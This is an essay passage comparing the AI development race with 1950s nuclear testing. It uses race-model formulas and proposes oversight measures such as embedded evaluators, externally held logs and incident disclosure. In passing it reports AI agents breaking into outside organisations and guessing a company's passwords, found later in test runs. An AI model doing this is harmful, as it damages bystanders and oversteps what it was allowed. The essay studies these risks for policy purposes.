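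A race also encourages secrecy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that secrecy makes it harder for the public to debate the dangers. Companies have some good reasons for it, such as protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, from theft. But they do not need to hide the danger, as the Joint Chiefs wanted to in the announcement of the Nevada site. An AI company can describe a break-in to the victim without revealing how it trains its models.

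### Where the comparison fails

Most of the people who decided on nuclear tests did not live downwind, but a misaligned AI powerful enough to cause a global disaster would also threaten its makers. Armstrong and colleagues assume this when they give every team a payoff of 0 in a disaster, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. In *To regulate or not* (2019), an unsafe developer instead risks a setback that hurts only itself. Neither model describes fallout, which mainly hurt people who had no part in the race.

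A small change to the two-team example shows how much this matters. Suppose that a disaster hurts only bystanders, and that a winner who causes one keeps a share k of the prize. With µ and e still at 1, and nothing for the loser, the same reasoning gives

s = 1/2 − k / (1 − k).

If the winner keeps nothing after a disaster, s is 1/2, as before. If it keeps a fifth of the prize, s falls to 1/4 and the chance of disaster is three in four. If it keeps a third, neither team takes any precautions. Keeping part of the prize is closer to the AEC's position, because the agency kept its weapons data whether or not St George received fallout. It also fits the break-ins of 2026, which harmed other organisations much more than the developers' own offices. The shared danger of a global disaster may therefore do little to prevent smaller accidents.

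The harm from fallout also had limits, because fallout decayed and could not copy itself. Scientists could partly measure that harm by estimating deaths from the radiation dose. AI risk has no standard unit like the roentgen. Anthropic wrote in February that its models passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that the tests could not prove the risk was high either. In the inequality B > w × H, a company that gives the public full weight can still make a bad decision because it does not know H.

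Companies also lack the immunity that protected the American government. If a company's AI hacks an organisation, the victim can ordinarily sue the company for its losses, which gives developers a reason for care that the AEC did not have. But the victim can recover those losses only if it can prove what caused them and the company can pay. Anthropic's record share sale raised about $81 billion, and Amodei's own estimate of the damage from a dangerous swarm was several times higher. Congress could also take away the right to sue, as it did in 1984 for veterans who were suing nuclear contractors.

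The AI race also has more competitors than the nuclear race did. For most of the period of atmospheric testing, only two states raced, with Britain and France some way behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 count of 72 projects in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most tasks. Most of these projects were presumably far behind the leaders, but an agreement between two governments would not automatically cover them all, whereas the 1963 test ban covered the main nuclear powers.

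### Does a shared danger make developers more careful?

If an AI disaster would kill the developers too, they should take more care than the AEC did. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. The nuclear record gives this some support. Officials looked after Kurchatov, where their own staff lived, and the AEC took great care over the risk of an earthquake that everyone would have blamed on it. The autumn pauses also support it. In February Anthropic cited competitors as a reason to weaken its promises, but by November both companies had accepted delays that they said would lose them ground. Competition had not eased in the meantime, but the companies had seen what their agents could do.

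However, a developer's fear of its rival can cancel its fear of disaster. Let p be the chance of disaster if a company wins the race, q the chance if its rival wins, and D the harm that a disaster would do. If the rival will go ahead in any case, the harm that the company adds by winning is

(p − q) × D.

A company that thinks it is more careful than its rival believes that p is smaller than q. The result is then negative however large D is, so the company concludes that racing makes the world safer, and a bigger possible disaster only makes it more determined to win. Two companies may each estimate their own risk at 4% and the other's at 6%. They cannot both be right, and if their haste raises the risk to 8% no matter who wins, both have made the disaster more likely.

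AI developers can sincerely believe that going ahead reduces the harm, even while giving everyone's life full weight. AEC officials could not have believed this about St George, because cancelling the Harry test would have spared the town that fallout whatever Moscow did. The most they could conclude from the rivalry was that the test was worth the harm. This makes the AI developers' argument harder to resist than the AEC's.

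Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic can reduce the total risk compared with a world in which it did not exist, and that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He says he wants a "race to the top", in which good practices attract employees and customers, so that competitors copy them, rather than a rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, which is some evidence that this can happen. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic has to compete at the frontier to have this influence, and so pushes others to build superintelligence sooner.

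*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes the pessimistic argument further and concludes that players will race however large the catastrophe might be. That result assumes a contest in which coming second seems infinitely bad, and few real contests are like that. By Amodei's estimate, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and a six-week pause would not use up even a six-month lead. So far developers have accepted delays of weeks, but none has accepted one long enough to let a competitor overtake it for good. The pessimistic view will be harder to reject if companies refuse to pause whenever a rival has caught up.

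### Safeguards the tests lacked

The test record most strongly supports having a safety authority independent of the developer. The AEC overruled Shields Warren on the troops' positions and later let the military set its own limits. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement from September 2026, recommends something similar for the whole industry. These evaluators can watch and report but cannot stop a training run, though even that is more than anyone outside the AEC could do in 1953.

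Amodei wants legislation that would let regulators block models that lack adequate safeguards and make companies wait 60 to 90 days before a model could develop its own successor without human involvement, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. A published plan lets outsiders see when a company breaks its commitments, but a company liable only for departing from its plan has the same reason the AEC had to keep it vague.

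The next gap is in exposure records, which most of the men at the 1953 tests lacked. AI developers can record far more about their systems than the Army did about its soldiers, and Anthropic found its three break-ins by going back through its test runs. In its February policy, Anthropic included "eyes on everything" only as a goal. It meant keeping central logs of all critical development work and having AI systems search them for signs of trouble. The company would keep the logs itself.

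Like the pocket dosimeters at Badger, logs protect people only if someone reads them during a test and can stop it. An outside evaluator should also hold a copy, which could prevent a loss like that of the page recording the two Kazakh doctors' dissent. Judge Jenkins's rule in the Utah case would help too, because a company that failed to keep records would have to prove that its AI had not caused the harm.

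Prompt disclosure requires the least sacrifice, and its absence did the most avoidable damage in the 1950s. For AI developers, the equivalent of warning people about contaminated milk is telling an organisation about a break-in as soon as they discover it. Google's case shows that voluntary disclosure is not yet reliable. Amodei has proposed a legal duty to report serious incidents publicly, and the United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents. The hotline would help in a crisis between governments, but it would not warn a small company whose passwords an AI has guessed.

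In the race models, telling rivals how capable everyone is can make the race more dangerous, especially when they are close. The AEC never faced this problem in the same form. Reports of accidents and safety methods are less likely to increase the danger than reports of progress. OpenAI has nevertheless published figures on its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, and has asked others to do the same so that everyone can monitor the pace of development. This would help to enforce an agreement to slow down, much as seismographs helped to make a test ban possible. Without an agreement, companies would mainly learn from the same figures how far they had to go to catch up.
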